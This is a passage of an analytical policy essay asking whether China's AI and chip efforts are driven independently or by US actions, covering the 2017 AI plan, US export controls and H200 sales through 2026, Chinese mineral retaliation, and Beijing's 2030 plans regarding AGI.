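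In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. Experts had thought a machine would need about another decade to do this. Two months later Beijing issued a three-year AI plan under Internet Plus, its programme for bringing the internet into older industries. By July 2016 the central authorities had approved work on the larger 2017 plan.

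Kania judges that AlphaGo's victory helped prompt that decision. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told the New York Times that the Go defeats played a role, according to Quartz. The Times did not name them, so nobody can check how close they were to the decision, but their account fits the dates.

A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations compares the effect of AlphaGo's victory on Beijing to that of Sputnik, the 1957 Soviet satellite, which showed Americans both that they were behind in rocketry and that rocketry mattered. Only the first lesson is about a rival. Beijing also learned from AlphaGo's victory that machines could do something people had thought was years away, and it could have learned the same thing from a Chinese or Canadian team. Beijing was therefore reacting partly to a rival and partly to news about the technology, and the surviving accounts don't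 show in what proportion.

AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie, the world's best player, in May 2017 cannot have started the plan, though it may have added urgency at the end. The authorities had approved the drafting ten months before the match, and the drafters finished on 8 July, six weeks after it. Some retellings still wrongly choose this match, which Beijing barred from live coverage, as the starting point. The Star Tribune, reviewing a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, dates China's "Sputnik moment" to 27 May 2017.

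The Obama White House published its AI reports in October 2016, after the Chinese authorities had approved the drafting of the plan, so the reports cannot explain that decision. But the drafters then had nine months to read them, and the plan's passage about developed countries' strategies probably refers to them in part. In Kania's account, AlphaGo looked like one more sign of an American lead, alongside American plans from that year.

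The reports may have mattered more for AI's rank among Beijing's priorities. In August 2016 the government launched fifteen science megaprojects to run until 2030, none of them on AI. It added "AI 2.0" as the sixteenth only in May 2017. American strategies could have helped raise AI's standing in those months, but so could lobbying by Chinese companies or progress on the draft.

In February 2017, between those two dates, China's economic planning commission said it would fund a national deep-learning laboratory under Baidu. According to Quartz, the laboratory was clearly modelled on DeepMind. If so, this was also a reaction, but a mild one, in which officials borrowed a good idea from abroad without necessarily fearing the people who had it.

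Work on the plan may have begun before AlphaGo's victory. In *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (2020), Wu, Lu and Zhu, who describe themselves as experts involved in various stages of the plan, date it 2015–2030. But 2015 may only mark the start of a planning period rather than the year work began.

Military interest was also strong. Shortly before the plan appeared, Chinese military experts called AI the country's most important dual-use (civilian and military) technology. Three military organisations later joined the office that carried out the plan. American defence plans may have encouraged that interest, but the plan's drafters did not refer to any.

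### Three readings by the translators

The four translators offered three readings of the document. Rogier Creemers, of the Leiden Asia Centre, read it as routine central planning, in which party leaders name the main tension of the period and officials divide it into smaller problems to solve. At the time, that tension was between the nation's material needs and its lagging productivity. He compared the plan to a wish list for Santa, with little on how to achieve the wishes beyond spending money, and thought some phrases were there only to soothe parts of the bureaucracy. He still expected considerable resources to follow. He thought it was a mistake to see the plan only as a ploy for world domination, because Chinese officials were concentrating on domestic problems such as the cost of healthcare.

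Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the plan as a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence. The plan placed a new AI office inside the ministry and linked AI to almost every other science programme. This is weaker evidence for an independent drive than it first appears, because a ministry defending its position doesn't need an American threat but has good reason to use one. A secretive American AI project would help it in the next budget dispute, even if nobody there was afraid.

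Kania took the ambition more seriously. She argued that Chinese leaders regard innovation, and AI above all, as central to international competition, and that the plan's detailed agenda and funding could put China ahead of the United States. Her forecast doesn't settle why Beijing was making the effort, because a government might want to lead in AI for the benefits or because it fears a rival that leads.

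Creemers's reading seems to fit the text best, since the plan covers fisheries and smart courts. But it explains the plan's form better than its timing. Chinese planners had been writing documents of this kind for decades, so routine doesn't explain why they wrote one about AI in 2016.

### Companies before the state

Chinese companies invested in AI well before the state had a strategy for it. Baidu opened an institute for deep learning in 2013 and a Silicon Valley AI laboratory in 2014. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) argues that the government was joining a push into AI that private companies had started. In November 2017 officials named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech company iFlytek as a "national team" and chose each to lead a field in which it was already working.

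New America ranks commercial causes first in explaining the investment boom. The big internet companies had found that they could use AI and their huge stores of data to solve everyday operating problems and start new lines of business. New America cites an estimate that China received 48% of the equity funding for AI in 2017, against 38% for the United States. The commercial motive is the best evidence for an independent drive in this episode, because a company that expects to make money from Chinese customers will invest whether or not an American lab tightens its security.

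The state's own effort is harder to measure, because the government does not publish its total spending on AI research. The plan has no budget, and its drafters told officials to make full use of existing funds and attract private money. For the 2020 round of its AI megaproject, the central government planned to spend about 560 million yuan (roughly $80 million) on 22 research tasks, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's guide for applicants, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*. In three of the four fields, applicants had to at least match the central money with funds from other sources. By comparison, Baidu alone had announced an extra $1.5 billion over three years for its driverless-car programme. But this was only one round of one programme, and cities also had their own funds, such as Hangzhou's, which was to invest 10 billion yuan in an AI park.

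Beijing had said it wanted to lead in AI but was doing little to replace the foreign processors that China's leading AI companies relied on. New America found no serious Chinese effort to close the gap in graphics processors, which companies use to train AI models, while more than $40 billion was going into memory chips and contract manufacturing.

New America also notes that earlier national campaigns for big data and the internet of things seemed to fade. In early 2018, it was unclear whether the AI campaign would last. As with chips, a written goal does not by itself explain how hard China was trying several years later.

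### The missing subject of lab security

The plan doesn't mention how American labs guard their work, but this doesn't show that China doesn't care, because in 2017 there was very little lab security for the drafters to notice. Chinese academics, often with foreign co-authors, were publishing at the leading AI conferences. Tencent had just opened an AI laboratory in Seattle, and Alibaba's new research academy had advisory board members from MIT, Princeton and Harvard.

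An observation favours one account over another only if it is more likely under that account. Officials who were indifferent to lab security would have left it out of the plan. Officials who would have been alarmed by a closed lab would have left it out too, because the leading labs had not yet closed. In symbols,

P(no mention | indifferent) ≈ P(no mention | easily alarmed) ≈ 1,

so the ratio of the two probabilities, which measures the strength of the evidence, is close to one. The omission supports neither account.

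If the recorded foreign influences, a public match and published strategies, affected Chinese officials even slightly, then the broad claim that China's AI effort does not depend on foreign conduct is false for 2016–17. In the equation E = D + R(a), the reaction R(a) would have been above zero when a was a visible display of capability. The narrower claim about lab security is stronger, because a hardened lab can still make such displays by releasing products and announcing results. If the lab also published less, Beijing might even have less to react to.

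A defender of the spiral account could reply that AlphaGo shows how sensitive Chinese officials are to any sign of being behind. On this view, they might also read sudden silence from a leading American lab as such a sign, though nothing that happened in 2017 tests that.

The wording of the goal gives American conduct another way to affect Chinese effort. A target in yuan depends only on Chinese output, but being "world-leading" depends on what other countries achieve, so each American advance makes the 2030 goal harder to reach even if Beijing's reasons for wanting it stay the same. Tighter security at American labs may also leave China further behind, even though it does not improve the labs' models, because it cuts off what Chinese developers could have learned or copied. A government determined to reach the goal would then have to work harder, even if the goal had domestic origins and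 no one in Beijing mistook a guarded lab for a weapons project.

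## US chip controls tightened and loosened, 2018–2026

The United States first made a serious effort to hold back China's chip industry in 2018, a year after China published its AI plan. It tightened chip controls in stages until 2025, loosened them in part over the following year, and tightened them again in November 2026, so both the tightening test and the loosening test apply. When the controls tightened, China kept much the same goal but worked faster, shifted its money and bought more at home. It kept going when they loosened. That favours the independent-drive argument, although the American concessions were so brief and conditional that they are a poor guide to what a more generous policy might achieve.

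### ZTE and Huawei

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and halted its main business within weeks. Donald Trump intervened, and by July ZTE could buy from American companies again in return for a $1 billion fine and a new board. The department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and tightened the restrictions in 2020 by extending them to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. This cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of its best processors.

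China already wanted its own chips, but the emphasis of its plans changed. FDD quotes successive plans to show how old the goal is. The five-year plan for 2016–2020 lists chips among several promising industries, next to wearable devices and 5G. The plan for 2021–2025, which Beijing issued after Huawei had lost its suppliers, names chip design tools, key production equipment and high-purity materials, all of which foreigners could withhold. Made in China 2025 had already mentioned design tools, so that aim was not new.

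Huawei's behaviour changed much more. According to The Cipher Brief, its founder Ren Zhengfei told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 Chinese companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project told the same outlet that the date was not credible for the most advanced chips. Still, Huawei had once bought the best parts it could find anywhere, and it is hard to imagine it organising a domestic supply chain without the sanctions. It also kept getting chips from abroad. According to congressional testimony cited by The Cipher Brief, Huawei used shell companies to trick TSMC into making about 2 million chiplets, the small dies that go into its Ascend AI processors.

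### Three rounds of the Big Fund

China's national chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014. Its second round raised 204 billion in October 2019, five months after the US added Huawei to its Entity List. The third raised 340 billion in May 2024, about a year and a half after the broad US controls of October 2022. Each new round was larger and followed an American measure, which looks like a reaction.

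But the Chinese economy was growing too. The first two rounds each came to about 0.2% of that year's GDP, and the third to about 0.25%. By this measure, the Huawei sanctions made no visible difference to the fund, and the 2022 controls made at most a modest one. A fund that has spent its money also needs a new round regardless of US policy. However, China could have reacted through local funds, tax breaks or bank loans instead of the Big Fund. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in state chip funding from 2014 to 2030, but that total covers the years before and after every control, so it can't show whether the controls changed the funding.

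In early 2025, overall chip investment in China dipped slightly, but spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53%. The controls had made foreign equipment harder to get than anything else.

### October 2022 and the market for AI chips

After the broad controls of 7 October 2022, Nvidia, the US company that dominates the AI chip market, designed weaker chips that it could still sell to Chinese customers. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains how Washington restricted these chips too a year later. The 2022 rule had depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so designers could comply by slowing the links. The 2023 rule used performance density, or computing power relative to chip size. It also covered more equipment and extended licensing to 43 countries. Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20. Further rules in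 late 2024 put companies from across the Chinese supply chain on the Entity List, and in April 2025 Washington banned the H20 as well.

Chinese buyers kept buying from Nvidia for the first two years. Nvidia's China revenue rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, according to a table in Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). The article describes a steady collapse in Nvidia's China business, from 26% of its revenue to 13% over the same period, but that share fell because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew even faster.

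The real break came later. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC for data-centre AI chips shipped in China. The 2025 totals marked "about" follow from the percentage changes in the article.

| Supplier | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 1.2 million | 678,000 |
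| Huawei | over 300,000 | 572,000 |
| All suppliers | about 1.9 million | 2.0 million |

Nvidia's share fell from a little under two thirds to 34% in a year, while Huawei's reached 28%. Total shipments barely grew, so Chinese chipmakers gained mostly by replacing Nvidia. Nine of the eleven that IDC tracks shipped more than the year before.

These are counts of chips, though, and one Nvidia chip can do the work of several Chinese ones. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, with less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. IDC did not say which Nvidia chips it had counted, or whether it had included smuggled ones. American controls also do not fully explain the fall. In the first half of 2026, Washington was allowing sales of a better Nvidia chip, the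 H200, but Beijing had not yet approved any imports.

According to Bresnick, Beijing also told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools from Chinese makers. These orders suggest that many buyers would otherwise have chosen foreign products.

The AI boom makes it harder to say how much of the growth in Chinese chipmaking came from the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rules, and large technology companies everywhere then wanted more AI chips. Chinese chipmakers would have grown quickly even without the controls. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, credits both demand and American controls for a run of strong results in the third quarter of 2026, including a sevenfold rise in revenue at the memory-chip maker CXMT. But CXMT's chief executive attributed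 the rise to new capacity and to higher prices in a memory shortage, neither of which required an American ban. Moore Threads, which makes graphics processors and so competes directly with Nvidia, is more likely to have benefited from the controls. Its revenue grew almost nineteenfold, to a still modest total of about $230 million.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies had also been renting time on chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by trade lawyers, traces this to a gap in the 2023 rules, which banned sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly cover renting out computing time. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia soon ranked among the top importers of advanced AI chips. Bresnick reports that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, trained models in data centres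 outside China.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close the gap. Under the new rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will give companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres. The rule also covers chips already in place if a centre later takes on such customers, and sellers must keep records of who owns the companies renting the chips. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far too few to train a leading model. The rule also requires licences for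 most shipments of advanced chips to the four South-East Asian countries and Brazil.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule would cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, several times what Nvidia had earned in China in 2024. Some of that loss would presumably come from other customers in the five countries, but the forecast still suggests that many Chinese companies had kept using American chips after they stopped buying them.

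Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion", and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Any change in Chinese budgets or purchasing will take longer to appear. One Chinese analyst, speaking to Global Times, predicted that a long interruption in the supply of Nvidia chips could speed up the move to domestic ones.

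### Did the controls backfire?

Critics say the controls have produced the self-reliant China that Washington wanted to prevent. The Cipher Brief writes that the controls "supercharged" an existing drive, because Chinese companies had to find workarounds. DeepSeek, for example, trained its models on the weakened H800 chip and came close to matching the best American reasoning model of the time.

The most systematic evidence for a change in behaviour concerns software. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers copied openly published language-model projects to work on them. Around major American policy events, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per Chinese-linked project, against 0.012 per American-linked one. The gap was widest around the export controls that directly limited access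 to computing power. After October 2022, Chinese research also moved towards methods that need less computing power. Jin and colleagues note that China was promoting open-source AI before the chip controls escalated, so they too describe a change in the pace of an existing policy. Their evidence is a correlation, and some of the rise could have other causes, since Chinese developers were already adopting language models quickly and a popular model may have been released near one of the chosen dates.

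The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further, arguing that treating AI as a race that one side must win is becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. If Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. This is the most alarming version of the spiral account, but it is hypothetical. China's recorded responses have been spending, substitution and trade measures.

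FDD disputes the charge that the controls backfired, pointing out that Chinese companies using weaker chips need more of them, along with more electricity and larger data centres, to do the same work. Rasser says the alternative, keeping China dependent on Western chips indefinitely, was never realistic given decades of Chinese industrial policy.

The critics mostly have evidence that China tries harder, while FDD has evidence that China gets less from its effort. Both can be right. Only the effort matters for the independent-drive argument, and on that question the critics have the better case. Some of the extra effort, especially in companies, was a reaction to the controls, but how much is uncertain because the AI boom arrived at the same time.

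Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, makes the best argument on the other side. He says that strict controls would now do little to further China's plans for self-sufficiency, because Beijing already assumes that Washington could cut it off at any time. He may well be right about 2026, but his claim is about the effect of one more control after China has had eight years to adjust. If American pressure strengthened China's drive until further pressure made no difference, the drive would look much like an independent one to anyone who observed only the later years.

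### The return of the H20 and H200

Washington began loosening its chip controls in the summer of 2025. In August Trump authorised licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, four months after banning it. FDD reports that official guidance and state media in China warned against relying on American chips. Nvidia's finance chief said the H20 had brought in only about $50 million in the third quarter.

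The larger concession came in December 2025, when Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more capable chip, to approved Chinese customers. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department would review licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, and each chip had to pass through the United States for testing, where the government charged a 25% tariff.

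Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many chips they wanted and considered making imports conditional on purchases of Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The first approved deliveries arrived only in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter, while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each, according to a Reuters report in CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

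A US official described H200 exports as "minimal", which fits the number of chips that reached mainland China better than it fits Nvidia's sales. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of H200s and related chips for the quarter ending in October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

Washington offered better chips, and Beijing left most of them in a warehouse. On its own, this looks like strong evidence that restraint achieves little. But Chinese companies still tried to buy Nvidia chips. By the end of October, the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year on China's unofficial market. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Without Beijing's intervention, these companies would probably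 have bought far more from Nvidia and less from Huawei.

The independent drive in this episode therefore came mainly from the Chinese state, which stopped private companies from responding to an American offer to sell H200s. The import limits were still a reaction to US policy, since Beijing had no need to ration the chips until Washington agreed to sell them, but they were not the reaction that advocates of restraint hope for.

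### An offer that could vanish

Beijing also had good reasons to distrust the offer. According to Tom's Hardware, American officials had come to believe that selling the H200 while holding back newer chips might slow China's push for independence. A Chinese planner who read that would have seen the offer as an attempt to keep China dependent and rejected it, whether or not Beijing was open to real reassurance.

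The supply was also unreliable. Mint reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, complained in September 2026 that the Americans say one day that they will sell a chip and the next day that they won't. "We can't be at the mercy of others forever," he said, adding that a slightly less advanced product was better than constant uncertainty. Huawei gains when its customers distrust Nvidia, so Xu was also making a sales pitch. But he was proved right within two months, when Washington restricted remote access and Nvidia stopped its H200 shipments. American policy remained hard to predict. A week after the new rule, Trump helped Jensen Huang, a leading opponent of strict chip controls, return as Nvidia's chief executive.

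According to Bresnick, a pause changes nothing because Beijing expects it to end. This is an argument against temporary restraint, and a supporter of restraint could accept it and conclude that Washington should have offered something earlier and harder to reverse.

China's experience around 2000 is a closer match for that kind of restraint, because China had fairly easy access to foreign technology for years. Beijing still revived its state chip projects in 2006, so even long access did not end the drive permanently. This gives some support to the broader claim that restraint achieves little, but chips mattered much less to both governments then.

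It is also unclear whether Washington could make an offer that Beijing would trust, because a president who promised ten years of chip supply would have no obvious way to bind his successors. In late November 2026, Republican congressman Michael McCaul said he expected both parties in the next Congress to support legislation on chip exports, and a White House adviser said the administration would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

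The pause in Entity List additions is an even weaker test. In June 2026 AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that Washington had added no companies since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. An interagency committee had approved adding more than 100, including DeepSeek and CXMT, but the Commerce Department had not published their names. According to people familiar with the matter, the official in charge feared escalating tensions with Beijing. China did not ease any of its chip policy in return, but Washington had never announced the pause or asked for anything in exchange. Chinese officials could see that new listings had stopped but could not know whether this was policy or delay, and they had no reason to think it would last.

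### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China has also responded to American controls by withholding minerals that the United States needs. In December 2024 it banned exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's widening chip controls, and notes that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. In April 2025 Beijing put export controls on seven rare earths that the car, defence and chip industries rely on, but this followed Trump's tariffs and should not count as a response to chip policy.

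The exchange in autumn 2025 is more informative. At the end of September, Washington extended the Entity List to any subsidiary at least half owned by a listed company. In October, Beijing widened its rare-earth controls. Trump and Xi met in South Korea late that month, and in November each side suspended its new measures for a year. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) says the American suspension followed the trade talks. The two countries were also in dispute over tariffs, so the subsidiary rule was probably not the only cause of China's retaliation, but that retaliation clearly rose and fell with American conduct.

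Chinese retaliation is a problem for the independent-drive argument, which is only about China's AI effort. In the equation E = D + R(a), effort (E) includes China's chip budget and domestic purchasing targets but not a ban on gallium exports. A new American control could therefore set off a costly trade dispute without changing China's effort. So for chips, the claim that hardening has little downside fails even if the claim about China's drive is right.

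Retaliation also seems to be the only Chinese response that American restraint has reduced, and only in part. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the China analyst Bonnie Glaser, who points out that general licensing requirements and a ban on exports to military users remain. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 escalation, according to a Reuters report cited in Digi24's *Dincolo de strălucirea summitului*.

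China also influenced US policy. Bresnick says that China's rare-earth controls "spooked" Washington into relaxing its technology policy. If so, the return of the H200 was partly a concession to Chinese pressure, and Beijing may have credited its own leverage. On 24 November 2026, eight days after the rule on overseas data centres, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January. Under the deterrence model, it would have pressed harder instead. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thought Beijing had an incentive to hold back because it needed Trump to stop further controls. China can still end the suspension at short notice.

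### Chips and locks

Much of the Chinese reaction to the chip controls depended on features of the chip trade that don't apply to lab security. When Nvidia's shipments to China fell by half a million chips in a year, Huawei and other suppliers had customers with money to spend and too few chips. A sales ban works like a subsidy for makers of substitutes. An American lab that secures its model weights creates no such customers, because nobody in China was paying it for them. Chinese developers might have to replace leaked methods with their own research, but most were already doing research to compete with one another.

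China would also find it harder to justify retaliating against tighter security at US labs. After the November rule, the Chinese Commerce Ministry complained that Washington was interfering in normal trade and cooperation between companies. Beijing can make that complaint about chips and offer minerals in exchange for relief, but it can't openly demand that an American company stay vulnerable to theft. Even if it resented lab security, it would have less to ask for in a negotiation.

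The rule on overseas data centres is closest to a lock in this case, because it leaves the chips where they are and limits who can use them. But it too ended a service that Chinese companies were paying for, and Lau could immediately say that it would set them back.

The chip case provides no evidence about the concern in the spiral account that a closed lab would leave Chinese officials guessing. Those officials could count the chips that did not arrive, so they knew roughly how much each control hurt them.

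## China's AI goals to 2030: wide use or AGI

The independent-drive argument applies only to goals China already has. Decades of work on chips suggest that Beijing would keep making them whatever American labs did, but that history doesn't show whether it would adopt a new goal on its own. People who fear an arms race mostly fear a Chinese state project to reach AGI, or superintelligence, before the United States. Beijing's plans to 2030 focus mainly on using AI across the economy and making chips at home, and they treat AGI as a research topic. If those plans reflect what Chinese leaders want, a state-led race to superintelligence would be a new goal, and American conduct could help lead them to adopt it.

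### Four plans

In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued instructions for "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through six fields, from scientific research to public services. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls it the framework for other Chinese economic and technology policies. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* is an English translation. In September the industry ministry and the planning commission published a plan for the electronics industry, which the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare summarised. The planning commission was also drafting a national data-centre programme around mid-2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*.

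| Plan | Main number | Chips and computing | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus (2025) | Over 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters | Absent from the measures on models |
| 15th Five-Year Plan (2026) | Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP by 2030 | "Unconventional measures" for chips, feasibility studies for very large clusters | "Exploring pathways towards general AI" |
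| Electronics plan (2026) | Over 30 trillion yuan in industry revenue by 2030 | High-performance processors, dense memory, much more computing power | None reported |
| Data-centre programme (2026 draft) | About 2 trillion yuan over five years | At least 80% domestic technology | None reported |

The AI Plus adoption target is easier to reach than it sounds. The State Council's examples of smart devices include phones, cars, watches and household gadgets with AI in them, so people will help meet the target by replacing their old phones. Ministries have since applied the initiative to particular industries. The manufacturing version, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, commits officials to selecting 1,000 benchmark companies. The State Council also wants researchers to try several technical paths for AI models and find more efficient ways to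 train and run them, and it wants universities to give students course credit for open-source work.

China's new five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments. But none of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures AI, though the plan does set a binding target for forest cover. The closest indicator is digital industries' share of GDP, which was 10.5% in 2024.

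EUCLERA's text calls for emergency treatment, or "unconventional measures", for chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other technologies that the drafters regard as critical or weak, but not for AI. AI appears in a separate list of frontier fields, next to quantum technology and biotechnology, and the first AI task there is to develop better AI chips.

The plan's phrase about general AI comes at the end of a sentence on AI agents, robots and other topics for innovation. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, reads the phrase as permission for researchers to pursue AGI without a state commitment to it. She notes that the government's annual work report for 2026 omits AGI, and argues that the Chinese term means "general-purpose", which describes what a tool can do without comparing it to human intelligence. But the term is also the usual Chinese one for AGI, so this last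 point proves little. Paul Triolo, in the same forum, translates the term as artificial general intelligence.

Costigan says this phrase is as close as the plan gets to AGI, but a line under brain science arguably gets closer. The goal there is to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", and "build" is a stronger verb than "explore". However, the line comes at the end of a list of tasks that are mostly about brain health and disease, and it has no date or budget.

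The electronics plan aims more openly to beat other countries, but at making and selling hardware. Its drafters, who began work in July 2025, want China to have an overwhelming advantage over foreign rivals by 2030 in products ranging from chips to consumer electronics. They also want chips that work better with large AI models, and wider use of humanoid robots and self-driving systems.

### What 2 trillion yuan would buy

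The data-centre programme is the best candidate for a state AGI project because of its size. It would cost about $295 billion over five years, or $59 billion a year, funded mostly by long-term government bonds and state funds. The Decoder compares it with the roughly $725 billion that American technology giants plan to spend on AI in 2026 alone. Chinese technology companies will spend nearly 600 billion yuan on AI this year, according to a China Telecom research institute cited by CursDeGuvernare. The state programme would add about 400 billion yuan a year, bringing the Chinese total to around a fifth of the American figure. The comparison is rough, because data centres cost less to build in China and the totals don't cover exactly the same things. China may also be limited by chips rather than money, since its factories can't yet make enough advanced ones.

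The programme's design suggests that it is meant for wide use of AI. State telecoms companies such as China Mobile would run most of the centres, and none of them is among the country's leading AI developers. By 2028 the programme would link scattered data centres into one network. Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, explains that such pooling is meant to send work to centres with spare capacity, so that China gets more from its hardware. A network like this suits millions of people running finished models, but training a leading model needs a great many chips working closely together, usually in one place. The five-year plan includes only feasibility studies for such clusters, although the State Council had already asked engineers to speed up work on the technology.

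The programme would still make a later race for AGI easier, though it is not one itself. A government that owned data centres filled with Chinese chips could turn part of them over to a single project at short notice, and American export controls would have less power to stop it.

### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between American companies. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent and regard today's methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and it is unclear whether they want it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of large investment in anything like a Manhattan Project for AGI. In their account, the leadership wants to use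 AI to move China away from an economy based on cheap exports.

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) told a US House of Representatives committee much the same. He said Chinese policymakers and most of the industry were competing in several other races: to make models efficient, to get people to use them and to build AI into physical machines. Robots are a main target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. Chan did find a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but it aims to build a self-sufficient chip supply chain. If he is right, Beijing knows how to organise an effort on that scale and has so far chosen to do so for chips.

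This reading fits the published plans well, but its evidence about beliefs is weaker. The article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke is undated but seems to come from the second half of 2025, and advisers can change their minds as models improve. By July 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, ranked third on one widely used comparison, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The reading's proponents also have policy goals. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want more cooperation with China, and Chan wants Washington to put less of its effort into export controls. Their opponents have interests too, since American AI companies cite the threat of Chinese AGI when they lobby against regulation.

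Rendall and colleagues, whose paper cites news from September 2026, still found that China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". But a government that was racing might not say so publicly.

### Unwilling or unable?

China's published plans may not show whether its government doesn't want AGI or can't yet afford to pursue it. Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency and adoption partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of computing power and capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone. With that much less to spend, a Chinese company has good reason to compete on cheap, widely used models, even if its founder hopes to build AGI.

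China's goals will become clearer as Chinese chips become more plentiful. If leaders prefer wide use of AI, the extra computing power should go to hospitals, factories and phones. If they have been waiting until they could compete on AGI, some of it should go to very large training runs, whether or not American labs have tightened their security.

The shortage comes partly from American export controls, so some of China's apparent preference for wide use is a reaction to the United States. But part of it probably has other causes, because the 2017 plan already strongly favored applications, five years before the broad chip controls.

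### Founders, soldiers and the security minister

The evidence for an AGI goal comes mostly from outside the planning system. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI, and Alibaba also talks about it. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Whether this counts against Chan's reading depends on who in China is talking, because the state, the companies and the armed forces may not share a goal.

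Chinese companies have considerable freedom to choose which kind of AI to build. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that the state does not direct firms to build specific models. It does make some choices cheaper than others. The finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20% advantage when officials compare bids, and subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half at some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the congressional commission on relations with China, finds that the leadership has put less pressure on labs over how they train models than over using domestic hardware.

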